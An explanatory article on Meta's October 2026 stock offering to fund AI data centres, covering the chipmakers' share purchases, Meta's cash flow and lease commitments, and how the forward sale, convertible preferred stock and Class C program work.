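# The purchase of Meta shares by AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom in October 2026

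## What happened in October 2026, and who are the four companies?

In late October 2026 Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, began selling its own stock to help pay for AI data centres. It planned to sell $37.5 billion straight away and up to $60 billion more from early 2027. Three of its chip suppliers were among the buyers. Nvidia said it would invest $3 billion and AMD $1 billion. Broadcom named no amount, though press reports put it at $1 billion. Nvidia and AMD each announced a wider partnership to supply Meta on the same day as their share purchase.

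On 26 October, Meta disclosed that AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom had given a non-binding indication of interest in buying up to $5 billion of its stock between them. They remained free to buy more, less or nothing. Meta's filing gave no amount for any one company, as EconoTimes noted in *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). Headlines about the deal blurred both points. A day later, Deutscher's *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (2026) described a plan to invest $5 billion.

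The headline of *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) mentions "millions" of AMD's EPYC CPUs (the general-purpose processors in a server) alongside the investment. The article describes these as processors that Meta has already installed over several generations, not as a new order. AMD had given the same figure in July, three months before the share sale, in a text that 台灣產經新聞網 published in Chinese as *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026).

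### The dates

- 21 October: Meta reported its third-quarter results. Capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers, reached $34.91 billion for the quarter. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus that spending, was minus $2.12 billion, according to 孙 (2026), in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*. In the same week Meta created Class C shares, which carry no vote. The later $60 billion is to come from these, as Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, reported.
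- 26 October, morning: Meta launched the sale. Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026) was out by 7:34 New York time, before the stock market opened. Meta offered $22.5 billion of Class A shares, its ordinary stock with one vote each, and 250 million "depositary shares" worth another $12.5 billion. These stand for slices of a preferred stock that turns into common stock in August 2029, as Deutscher (2026), in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock*, explained. Meta disclosed the chipmakers' interest at the same time. Its share price fell 1.9% that day, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026).
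- 26 October, late evening in California: Meta set the price and enlarged the Class A part to $25 billion, as dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026) reported. That meant 40 million shares at $625 each, by the count in EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). The whole plan grew from $95 billion to $97.5 billion.
- 27 October: Nvidia and AMD announced their amounts and their wider partnerships with Meta. AMD added that the first of its Helios racks were installed and under test at Meta, as Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta*, reported.

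Accounts of the week disagree by a day about when two events happened. The pricing release from Meta (2026) is datelined Menlo Park, 26 October, but time-stamped 05:01 UTC on the 27th, which probably explains why 孙, writing from Beijing, dates the increase to the 27th. Nvidia's web page for its announcement is dated 26 October, but KSL's *Nvidia, Meta deepen AI ties with $3 billion investment deal*, a Reuters story, places it on Tuesday the 27th.

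If the Tuesday date is right, investors who ordered shares on the Monday knew that the three suppliers might take up to $5 billion, but had no public statement of how much each would buy. The two amounts became public only once the price stood at $625. On the Tuesday afternoon, Deutscher still wrote that Meta would start the sale soon, which was already out of date.

### What it means to buy newly offered shares

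In an offering like this one, the company sells new shares and receives the money. Each earlier shareholder then owns a slightly smaller fraction of the business, an effect known as dilution. Most share purchases are instead trades between investors. If AMD had bought its Meta stock on the Nasdaq exchange, the $1 billion would have gone to the sellers, and Meta would have had nothing extra to spend on data centres. People ask whether the chipmakers are funding their own customer because the money went to Meta.

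The money for the Class A shares reaches Meta through banks. The banks sell borrowed shares to the buyers now, and Meta delivers new shares and collects the cash later, by 19 November 2027.

Meta had not raised money from a public sale of new shares since 2013, according to 孙, who cites the news site Semafor. It had recently been reducing the number of shares in circulation, and spent $3.16 billion buying back its own Class A shares in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2025).

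### What the chips and racks do

A CPU, or central processing unit, has relatively few powerful cores that can switch quickly between different kinds of task. It runs the operating system, the database and the web service. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks, because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs therefore do most of the computation for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users.

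CPUs have gained importance as AI products have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Meta's Muse agent, launched in September 2026, can operate websites, deal with email and book travel for a user. GPUs compute what the model should do next, but something else has to load the web page, run the program and pass the result back. In a July text carried by 台灣產經新聞網, AMD said that CPUs do this work, which includes coordinating agents, running tools and code, and managing data. AMD sells many CPUs and has an interest in stressing their role, but the division of labour it describes follows from how agents work.

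A custom AI chip is less flexible than a GPU. A company that runs a few kinds of model for billions of people can commission a chip that does little besides the work those models need, which saves electricity and money on each calculation. If the models change, though, the chip may no longer suit them well. Designing a custom chip also takes years and requires skills that few companies have in full, so the customer usually works with a specialist chip firm. Meta's own series is called the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, or MTIA.

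The largest models do not fit on a single GPU, so engineers spread them over many. These GPUs constantly exchange data, and a slow connection anywhere can leave expensive GPUs idle, so the connections matter almost as much as the chips. This is why Nvidia and AMD design and sell rack-scale systems, which combine processors, networking and cooling in a cabinet sold as one computer. Nvidia's DGX Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to Deutscher, and AMD's Helios also holds 72 GPUs. Other network chips connect the racks to one another, some by linking each server to the data centre's network and others by directing traffic through the network's switches.

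### Who buys and who sells

Meta makes its money from advertising. In the third quarter of 2025, an average of 3.54 billion people used its apps each day. Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier, at a 10% higher average price, and took in $51.24 billion. Its data centres run the systems that select which posts and ads each person sees, and they also train and run the Muse models used by the Muse agent. Capital expenditure was $19.37 billion that quarter and rose about 80%, to $34.91 billion, a year later.

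Meta is an unusually involved buyer of hardware. In February 2026, it described a "portfolio" approach that combines equipment from several suppliers with its own MTIA chips (Meta, 2026). It also shapes what the suppliers make. In October 2025, it introduced an open specification for a wider rack, and AMD built its Helios rack to that standard. AMD is also supplying a version of its Instinct GPU made for Meta's workloads.

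Nvidia is the leading seller of AI chips and also sells CPUs, complete racks and the networking between them. In February 2026, when Meta accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, it agreed to deploy "millions" of Nvidia processors over the next few years, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026). These were future deliveries, unlike the millions of EPYC CPUs, which are easy to misread the same way. In the October partnership, Meta "intends to expand" its use of Nvidia's newest GPUs and CPUs, according to Nvidia's press release, and the two companies will work on making the Muse models run faster and more cheaply.

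AMD sells much the same range: Instinct GPUs, EPYC CPUs, Pensando network chips and, with Helios, whole racks. It came to Meta's AI work as an established supplier of server CPUs and is trying to catch up with Nvidia in GPUs. Its big advance at Meta came on 24 February 2026, a week after the Nvidia agreement, when AMD and Meta announced a deal for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs.

Broadcom helps large customers develop custom chips, including Meta's MTIA. It also sells the network chips that direct traffic inside data centres, but it has no GPU that competes with Nvidia's and AMD's. Its business with Meta therefore grows when Meta relies more on its own chip designs, which may mean Meta buys fewer GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. A bigger network can also bring Broadcom orders, whichever processors Meta uses.

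### Why the orders come in gigawatts

A gigawatt is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies measure these computer purchases in gigawatts because electricity often limits the size of a data centre. The operator has to secure a grid connection or new power stations years in advance, and can then install only as many chips as that supply will run. Meta is building four clusters of more than 1 gigawatt each, and the largest, the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, is to reach 5 gigawatts. Deutscher reports that Meta will commission ten new power plants for Hyperion alone.

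Gigawatts also suit long contracts. The February agreement covers several generations of Instinct GPUs, according to AMD (2026), with shipments for the first gigawatt due to begin in the second half of 2026. The same number of chips would mean something different for a model four years away than for this year's, but the power supply Meta has to prepare stays comparable. If one rack of 72 GPUs, with its share of the cooling, draws roughly 200 kilowatts, a gigawatt would run about 5,000 racks, or 360,000 GPUs. The true number depends on the rack and on whether the parties count the power of the chips alone or of the whole building.

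A gigawatt is a unit of power, so it doesn't determine how much computing Meta gets or how much it pays. Newer chips generally do more work per watt, so the sixth gigawatt should give Meta considerably more computing than the first. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, would put the price only at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, in purchases spread over five years. Even at $10 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of that range, the full 6 gigawatts would bring AMD $60 billion in sales, compared with the $1 billion it has said it will invest in Meta's stock.

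## Why did Meta sell shares when it held $82 billion in cash and securities?

At the end of September 2026, Meta held $82.45 billion in cash and securities, about $1.5 billion more than its long-term debt of $80.92 billion. Its ordinary business produced a great deal of cash, but Meta was spending slightly more than that on data centres and equipment. It had also signed contracts committing it to far larger payments in later years. Meta could easily have paid its bills that autumn without selling shares, so the sale makes more sense as preparation for 2027 and beyond.

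### The third quarter of 2026

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the quarter, 26% more than a year earlier. Costs grew 68%, and operating profit fell 37% to $12.99 billion. A large part of the extra cost was a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement Meta reached in August with US state attorneys general over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, operating profit would have been about $22.88 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

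The settlement explains little of the cash shortfall, because Meta will pay most of the settlement in annual instalments over ten years. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reported that operations brought in $32.79 billion of cash during the quarter. Capital expenditure, including principal payments on finance leases (leases that work much like buying an asset on credit), was $34.91 billion, leaving free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) reported that this was Meta's first shortfall in more than a decade.

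A year earlier, free cash flow had been positive, at $10.63 billion. Adding back that quarter's capital expenditure gives about $30 billion in cash from operations. Cash from operations grew by roughly 9% over the year, far more slowly than capital expenditure. By the second quarter of 2026, free cash flow had already fallen to $784 million (Meta, 2026).

At $2.12 billion a quarter, Meta would take almost ten years to use up its cash and securities, but its spending is still rising. In October, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, having raised the lower figure from $130 billion. It spent about $66 billion of that in the second and third quarters. If it spent no more in the first quarter than in the second, it will have to spend at least $38 billion in the fourth to reach $135 billion. Meta also expects higher revenue, of $73 billion to $76 billion,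 which should cover part of the increase.

The gap could become much wider in 2027. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes a note in which Melissa Otto of S&P Global put expected spending on technology infrastructure across the industry at $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Analysts expected about $140 billion of the 2026 total to come from Meta. If Meta's spending grew in line with the industry's, it would reach about $213 billion in 2027. Meta's operations produced $96.87 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $129 billion at an annual rate. Even if that grew by 20%, Meta would be about $58 billion short, which would use up most of its $82 billion in cash and securities in a year. This calculation is a rough illustration and not a forecast by Meta.

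Meta may also need some of the money for its legal cases. On 21 October, the day Meta reported its results, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay a $25 billion civil penalty in a privacy case. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta intends to appeal and told investors it might have to post a bond or other collateral during the appeal. Collateral for the full amount would tie up about 30% of Meta's cash and securities. The penalty carries 15% interest, or about $3.75 billion a year. Meta has set aside money for the case but has not disclosed how much.

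The settlement with the states could cost up to $18.59 billion, though about $5.3 billion of that is payable only under certain conditions. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, warned of further legal and regulatory risks, including more trials over young users, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

### The $825 billion of commitments

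Meta's quarterly filing shows that by the end of September, the company had committed to about $825 billion of future spending, much more than any figure in its results. 张's *Meta未来支出承诺飙至8250亿美元，信用风险指标创历史新高* divides this into three parts: $355.7 billion of leases that have not started, $454.5 billion of contracts that Meta cannot cancel, and up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing capacity over five years. Meta will owe less for the cloud capacity if the provider sells some of it to other customers.

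The leases mainly cover data centres and energy infrastructure. A lease starts when the landlord hands over a usable building, which may be years after the signing. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that until then the tenant pays no rent and US accounting rules keep the lease off its balance sheet. Companies disclose the sum of all the future payments in a footnote, without discounting them for the time until they are due. Meta's leases start between late 2026 and 2036. Its June filing gave their lengths as just over one year to 30 years, so the last payments could fall in the 2060s. The $355.7 billion is therefore a real obligation, but a much smaller burden than a debt of the same size due today.

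The $454.5 billion of contracts falls due sooner. Most of it is for computing capacity rented from other companies, energy for data centres, and consumer hardware for Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality and smart glasses business. In March, Meta (2026) also listed servers and network equipment under this heading. Some of these payments will later appear as capital expenditure and others as running costs, so it would be wrong to add the $825 billion to Meta's spending guidance.

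According to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, Meta had $349.31 billion of contracts on 30 June, with $53.52 billion due in the rest of 2026 and $81.65 billion in 2027. Meta would therefore pay almost 40% of the total within 18 months. If the September total follows a similar pattern, more than $100 billion will fall due in 2027.

The commitments nearly doubled in six months:

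| Billions of dollars | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not started | 182.9 | about 279 | 355.7 |
| Non-cancelable contracts | 237.7 | 349.3 | 454.5 |
| Total of the two | 420.6 | about 628 | 810.2 |

Investors already knew about some of the last increase. In its filing for the June quarter, Meta disclosed another $68 billion of data centre leases signed in July, which brought the known total close to $700 billion.

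Other large technology companies have signed leases on this scale. On 22 November, Sean estimated that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together had about $1.3 trillion in leases that had not yet started, with Meta accounting for about 27%. The other four run large cloud businesses and can rent spare computing capacity to customers. Meta generally does not, so it would bear the whole cost of building too much, as 张 points out. Investors have repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whether the company will start a cloud business, but have not had a clear answer.

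### What each source of money costs shareholders

Meta says it will pay for the expansion with cash from operations, investment-grade debt, partnerships and equity. Using cash from operations creates no new claim on the company, though shareholders give up the dividends and buybacks it could have funded. By the third quarter, Meta was already spending all of its cash from operations.

Borrowing doesn't reduce shareholders' percentage stakes in a company, but Meta has to pay lenders before shareholders, whether or not its AI products succeed. Lenders were also becoming uneasy in October. Investors can insure a company's bonds against default with a contract called a credit default swap. On 22 October, the price of five-year cover on Meta rose to about 119.3 basis points, or about $119,300 a year to insure $10 million of debt. This was the highest price since trading in the contract began.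 Meta's bonds also weakened against US government bonds. Prices for similar insurance on Oracle, Microsoft and Broadcom rose the same day, which suggests that the worry was partly about borrowing across the whole industry.

Meta launched the share sale four days later. Zuckerberg's holding companies had approved the new class of stock on 20 October, so Meta was already preparing to raise equity before the price of the insurance jumped. Lenders' unease may still have influenced how much it decided to raise, or when.

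In a partnership, another investor typically pays for a building or equipment and the technology company pays to use it. SpaceX announced such a deal on the day Meta launched its sale. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with principal payments totaling about $40 billion. A partnership doesn't dilute shareholders or require the company to provide all the money at the start. But the rent includes the investor's profit, and the company usually has to keep paying even if it no longer needs the equipment.

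Equity is the only one of the outside funding sources that Meta never has to repay. The new shareholders bear part of the loss if the AI investments fail, but they also take part of any gain from those investments for as long as the shares exist.

Meta's October sale of 40 million new Class A ordinary shares for $25 billion would give the buyers about 1.5% of the company, based on the roughly 2.57 billion shares implied by its third-quarter profit of $9.86 billion, or $3.83 a share. Without the settlement charge, Meta would have earned $7.40 a share in the quarter, so the new shares' part of the profit would have been about $296 million. Borrowing $25 billion at an assumed interest rate of 5% would cost about $312 million a quarter, before tax relief. The two costs are close at first, but the interest on a bond stays the same until Meta repays it, while the new shareholders' part of the profit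 grows with the company. Selling shares will therefore prove more expensive than borrowing if Meta's AI plans work, and cheaper if they don't.

Alphabet, Google's parent company and another large, profitable technology company, accepted the same cost when it sold $84.75 billion of equity in June 2026, according to Almazora. Meta's plan is larger, at $97.5 billion, but up to $60 billion of that depends on shares that do not exist yet. Alphabet's sale was more than twice the size of the part that Meta priced in October. The three chipmakers might contribute up to $5 billion to that part.

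### The Class C shares

The shares still to come are non-voting Class C shares. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), an information statement for shareholders, describes the plan. A charter change will create the new class on 19 January 2027. Meta will then give shareholders one Class C share for each Class A share or ten-vote Class B share they own.

This first step raises no money and doesn't dilute existing shareholders. Someone with 100 Class A shares will also have 100 Class C shares, but the same 100 votes and the same fraction of the company. Because there will be twice as many shares, each should be worth roughly half as much, as in a two-for-one stock split. Dilution will begin when Meta sells additional Class C shares to new investors, which it expects to do "from time to time".

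Investors may pay less for a share without a vote, especially if few people trade it. Meta's board also wants to keep any such discount small by handing out enough Class C shares at the start to create a large and active market. A discount would hurt existing shareholders, since Meta would have to sell more of the company to raise the same amount.

Zuckerberg had enough votes to approve the plan alone, so other shareholders could not block it. Seven of his holding companies own 315.8 million Class B shares, which carry 56.1% of the votes, and they approved the plan by written consent on 20 October. Meta did not hold a shareholder meeting or ask anyone else to vote. A special committee of independent directors had reviewed the plan and unanimously recommended it, which gave other shareholders some protection.

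Those 315.8 million shares are only about 12% of the company but carry 56.1% of the votes, so the type of share that Meta sells matters. Suppose it raised $60 billion by selling Class A shares at $625, the price in October. It would issue 96 million shares with one vote each, and the holding companies' portion of the vote would fall to about 55.2%. If Meta raised the same amount by selling Class C shares, that portion would stay at 56.1%. In both cases the buyers would own about 3.6% of Meta, diluting every other shareholder, including Zuckerberg.

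Selling non-voting rather than voting stock changes the holding companies' share of the votes by less than one percentage point. Meta would have to sell about 690 million Class A shares, worth about $430 billion at the October price, to push the holding companies below half of the votes. So Zuckerberg did not need non-voting stock to keep control through this sale. Non-voting stock becomes more useful if Meta keeps raising money for years. Meta can also use these Class C shares to buy other companies and pay employees.

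Class C shares also help Zuckerberg personally. He gives up ten votes with each Class B share he sells, but after January he can sell Class C shares without losing any votes. An agreement with the company limits how quickly he can do this. He may immediately sell 20% of the Class C shares he receives, or 10% of his total economic stake, since Class C shares will make up half of it. In return, he has agreed to remain a resident of California, or of wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. The agreement also allows further dividends in Class C shares, but only if the stock price reaches targets the board calls "extraordinary" and Meta meets certain other conditions. The board added that Zuckerberg's stake gives him enough incentive without a salary or stock awards.

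The residence condition relates to Proposition 40, a California ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on the state's billionaires. Zuckerberg had told Meta's leadership that he was considering leaving the state because of it. At $625 a share, his holding companies' stake is worth about $197 billion. A 5% tax on that would be almost $10 billion, and the shares he may sell at once would bring in almost $20 billion before any tax on the sale. That money would go to Zuckerberg, not Meta. If he sells early in 2027, he could be offering Class C shares in the same months as the company.

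### Meta's case for the spending, and the doubts

"Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said when Meta reported its third-quarter results. The best evidence for this is in advertising. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more per ad, and advertising revenue rose from $50.08 billion to $63.06 billion. Better AI for choosing ads may well have contributed, though these totals are not enough to determine how much of the growth it caused.

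Meta's newer AI products have earned little revenue so far. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada opened accounts for the Muse agent in about six weeks, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That is a quick start, but many of them may not use Muse regularly or pay for it, and the number is small compared with the average of 3.64 billion people who used Meta's apps each day in September. Li expects the AI businesses to begin adding revenue in 2027. Meta will therefore have to pay for a large part of the expansion before it learns how much people will spend on the products.

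Meta is also shifting investment from Reality Labs to AI, and expects the division's loss to fall from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027. The $3–4 billion saved would cover less than two weeks of capital expenditure at the third quarter's rate.

Shareholders liked the results at first, and Meta's stock rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading on 21 October. Otto had written beforehand that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns. When Meta launched the share sale, Almazora reported that analysts at the investment bank William Blair expected investors "to continue to question the financing and potential for future capital raises". Even the full $97.5 billion would cover only about eight months of capital expenditure at the rate Meta has forecast for 2026.

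## How does the share sale work, and when does Meta get the money?

Only about $12.5 billion of the $97.5 billion in the headlines was due to reach Meta when the October sale closed. Another $24.9 billion is due by November 2027. The remaining $60 billion is the upper limit of a program that Meta plans to start in early 2027.

| Part of the plan | Amount | Price | When Meta gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
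| Class A shares, through a forward sale | $25 billion | $625 a share | On one or more dates up to 19 November 2027 |
| Depositary shares in convertible preferred stock | $12.5 billion | $50 each | When the sale closes |
| Class C shares, through an at-the-market program | Up to $60 billion | Market price on the day | As Meta sells them, from early 2027 |

### How Meta found buyers in a day

Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, the banks running the sale, collected orders from large investors between the launch on Monday morning and the pricing that night. The orders came to about five times the number of Class A shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 杨 in *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购，超半数分配给长期投资者及现有股东*. That demand probably explains why Meta could enlarge the Class A offering by $2.5 billion within hours. The 15 investors with the largest allocations took about 70% of the shares,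 an average of nearly $1.2 billion each. More than half of the shares went to long-term investors and existing shareholders.

The price of $625 was 2.7% below the previous Friday's close of about $642. Meta's stock had already dropped to about $630 during trading on Monday, so the discount to the latest price was less than 1%. The stock closed at $620 on Tuesday, leaving the buyers with a small paper loss.

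### The forward sale, step by step

In an ordinary offering, the company issues new shares and receives the money a few days later. For the Class A shares, Meta used a forward sale agreement, which separates the investors' purchase from Meta's own sale. EconoTimes named the banks and gave the main terms:

1. Meta agreed to deliver 40 million new Class A shares to two "forward purchasers", Morgan Stanley Capital Services and Goldman Sachs & Co., by 19 November 2027.
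2. The two firms or their affiliates borrow existing Meta shares from other investors. The usual lenders are index funds and pension funds, which earn a fee and hold collateral until they get their shares back.
3. Underwriters sell the borrowed shares to the public at $625. The buyers pay $25 billion and become ordinary shareholders, with votes. Meta receives nothing at this stage, which it expected to finish on 29 October 2026.
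4. On one or more later dates, Meta issues the new shares to the forward purchasers and they pay for them. Meta expects about $24.9 billion for all 40 million, before expenses.
5. The banks use the new shares to repay the investors who lent them stock.

The banks owe 40 million shares to the lenders and are due to receive 40 million from Meta, so a rise or fall in Meta's stock has almost no effect on them. The number of Meta shares in existence stays the same until the fourth step, so the dilution of existing shareholders is delayed, as is the payment to Meta.

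Meta's $24.9 billion is about $622.50 a share, which is about $2.50 less than the offering price. The difference comes to $100 million, or 0.4% of the total, and is mainly the banks' small fee for selling the stock.

### How the forward price moves

The price in a forward sale usually changes a little each day. The buyers' cash earns interest until Meta delivers the shares, whether the banks hold it or have placed it with the share lenders as collateral. Most agreements therefore raise the forward price daily by a short-term interest rate, minus a margin that the banks keep. They also subtract any dividends the company pays before delivery, because the banks have to pay the share lenders the same amount. If the stock becomes expensive to borrow, the extra cost is usually subtracted too.

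If the interest rate were 3% a year after subtracting the banks' margin, and Meta waited a year to deliver the shares, the price would rise from $622.50 to about $641, less Meta's small quarterly dividends. Meta would collect roughly $25.6 billion, about $700 million more than if it delivered at once. It could have earned close to that by taking the money in October and investing it in short-term government debt, so waiting costs Meta little. If interest rates fell below the banks' margin, the forward price would go down over time.

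According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), shareholders must receive their free Class C shares within five business days of the new class being created, which means by 26 January 2027. That should roughly halve the price of each Class A share. Investors who lent Class A shares to the banks in October will expect the Class C shares they would otherwise have received. If Meta then delivered 40 million Class A shares but no Class C shares, the banks would be 40 million Class C shares short.

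Forward agreements normally provide for adjustments after a stock dividend. The simplest adjustment would be for Meta to deliver one Class C share with each Class A share and still receive about $24.9 billion in total. No adjustment would be needed for any shares that Meta delivers before the January distribution.

### Settling in cash or with fewer shares

A company can often choose to settle a forward sale without delivering all the shares. In a cash settlement, the banks buy shares on the exchange to return to the lenders, and either the company or the banks pay the other side the difference between the market price and the forward price. In a net share settlement, the side that owes the difference delivers stock of that value instead. The table shows the result for all 40 million shares at $622.50, leaving out interest and the Class C adjustment. The first two prices are from November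 2026, and the third is hypothetical.

| Market price | Cost to the banks of 40 million shares | Cash settlement | Net share settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $560.84 | $22.4 billion | Meta receives $2.5 billion | Meta receives 4.4 million shares |
| $630.99 | $25.2 billion | Meta pays $0.3 billion | Meta delivers 0.5 million shares |
| $700 | $28.0 billion | Meta pays $3.1 billion | Meta delivers 4.4 million shares |

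Meta says it plans to issue and deliver the shares, the only method that would raise the full $25 billion whatever the stock price is at the time. The other two methods would raise far less, and suit a company that no longer needs the capital and wants to avoid most of the dilution.

The banks can typically demand early settlement if they can no longer borrow the stock, if borrowing it becomes too expensive, or after certain events such as a merger. Meta would then have to issue the shares sooner than planned, and the banks would pay for them at that point.

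### Why a company would want to wait

Meta wanted the money for 2027 and beyond, and a forward sale lets it collect the cash in pieces as its bills come due. For example, it could deliver 10 million shares in each of four quarters and collect about $6.2 billion each time.

Meta could also have waited and sold the shares in 2027, but it would have risked a lower price. On 20 November, less than four weeks after the sale, the stock fell 5.9% to $560.84, according to Earnings Feed's *META*. Raising $25 billion at that price would have taken 44.6 million shares, 4.6 million more than Meta had agreed to deliver. The fall did not affect Meta's forward price, but it left the October buyers with a paper loss of about $2.6 billion on their 40 million shares.

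The October buyers had recovered their loss and were slightly ahead by 30 November. InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026) reported that Meta's chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, gave notice of a small sale on that date at an average of $630.99 a share. If the stock keeps rising, Meta will have sold too cheaply, as it would have in an ordinary offering at $625.

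Waiting also helps Meta's reported earnings per share. Meta will divide its profit among about 1.6% more shares once it issues the 40 million. Until then, US accounting rules add shares to the diluted share count only when the average market price is above the forward price. The calculation is similar to the one for net shares in the table, so an average price of $700 would add about 4.4 million shares instead of 40 million.

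Meta could also use the agreement as a reserve, delivering shares early to collect the cash if the New Mexico penalty required a large bond or lenders became more reluctant. Lenders assessing Meta's debt in October could also expect the company to receive $24.9 billion within 13 months from new equity, which would rank below that debt.

### Where a chipmaker's payment goes

界面's *Meta拟融资350亿美元并计划推出600亿美元股票发行计划，加码AI基础设施投资* (2026) reported that the three chipmakers expressed interest in the Class A shares. Any purchase they made in the offering therefore went through the forward sale. If AMD invested its $1 billion at $625 a share, it would have bought 1.6 million shares. On the closing day, it would have paid the underwriters and received shares that the banks had borrowed, perhaps from a pension fund. The banks or the fund would then have held the cash.

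Meta would be paid for those 1.6 million shares only when it settled that part of the agreement, which could be more than a year later. It would then issue 1.6 million new shares to the banks and receive about $996 million, plus any interest adjustment. The banks would give the new shares to the pension fund. AMD would already have its shares and would not be involved. If Meta chose cash settlement instead, it would never receive the $996 million, even though AMD had paid in full.

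If Meta paid AMD for Helios racks in November 2026 before settling any of the forward sale, the money came from elsewhere, such as advertising revenue or existing cash. Meta was therefore not simply handing back the $1 billion AMD had paid for shares. The share purchase and the chip spending are still connected, but more weakly. A company that knows it can collect $24.9 billion next year can afford to spend more of its own cash this year, and a chipmaker's order for shares helps make the forward sale possible.

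### The convertible preferred stock

Meta gets the $12.5 billion part much sooner, at closing, because no forward agreement covers it. Meta put the amount after the banks' fees at about $12.5 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Meta普通股发行规模上调至250亿美元，此前为225亿美元* (2026). The underlying security is mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend for about three years and then converts into ordinary shares.

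Meta created 12.5 million preferred shares worth $1,000 each and divided them into 250 million depositary shares, each representing one-twentieth of a preferred share. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026) put the price at $50 per depositary share. The smaller units are easier to trade, and each entitles its holder to a proportional part of the dividend and of the ordinary shares at the end.

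Preferred stock normally ranks between a company's debt and its ordinary shares. Broadcom issued similar stock in 2019, and its *Description of Mandatory Convertible Preferred Stock* ranks holders ahead of ordinary shareholders, but behind lenders, both for dividends and if the company is wound up. In exchange for the dividend and the higher ranking, holders usually give up part of any rise in the price of the ordinary shares.

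This example of how the conversion works assumes a dividend of 6% a year, a starting price of $625 and an upper price of $750, which is 20% higher. These terms are plausible for a large company, but Meta's may differ. Each price covers one Class A share and the Class C share that Meta will distribute on it in January 2027.

Someone buys 1,000 depositary shares for $50,000. The number of ordinary shares they receive in August 2029 depends on the price at that time, which such agreements usually average over several weeks:

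- At $625 or below, the holder receives 80 shares, the number that $50,000 would have bought at the start.
- Between $625 and $750, the holder receives however many shares are worth $50,000.
- At $750 or above, the holder receives 66.7 shares, the number that $50,000 would buy at $750.

| Price in August 2029 | Shares received | Value of those shares | Value if the buyer had bought Class A at $625 |
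|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 80 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $700 | 71.4 | $50,000 | $56,000 |
| $900 | 66.7 | $60,000 | $72,000 |

The holder takes the whole loss if the stock falls, gains nothing from the first 20% of a rise, and gets five-sixths of the value of an ordinary holding above that. The dividend pays for this disadvantage. At 6% it would come to about $8,400 by August 2029. With that included, the preferred stock would do better than ordinary shares at any final price below about $730, and worse above it. (The comparison leaves out the dividend on Meta's ordinary shares, which is well under 1% a year.)

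Meta would issue 20 million shares at conversion if its stock price were $500, 17.9 million at $700 and 16.7 million at $900. It would issue the most shares if its stock did badly, but under these terms never more than 20 million, or about 0.8% of the company. It would also pay $750 million a year in dividends until the conversion. A $12.5 billion bond at 5% would cost $625 million a year in interest, which Meta could deduct from its taxable profit. Companies generally can't deduct preferred dividends. In exchange for the higher annual payments, Meta would receive cash now that it would never have to repay.

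Demand for the preferred stock was also several times the amount on offer, according to 杨. Meta kept that part at $12.5 billion and enlarged only the Class A part, possibly because the preferred stock costs it a dividend from the start, while the forward sale costs it little until it needs the money.

### The $60 billion at-the-market program

In an at-the-market program, a company hires banks to sell new shares on the exchange on its behalf. The company can set a minimum price and a number of shares to sell each day, and it can stop the sales at any time. Buyers pay the current market price and usually don't know that their shares are new. The company normally receives the money, minus a commission, one business day after each trade.

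Meta has said it may sell up to $60 billion of Class C shares and plans to start in the first quarter of 2027. It has to create the shares first. If it distributes them on the last permitted day, 26 January, it will have about nine weeks left in the quarter to start selling. It may sell much less, or nothing, and it may spread the sales over several years. To sell the full amount in one year of about 250 trading days, it would have to sell about $240 million of shares every trading day.

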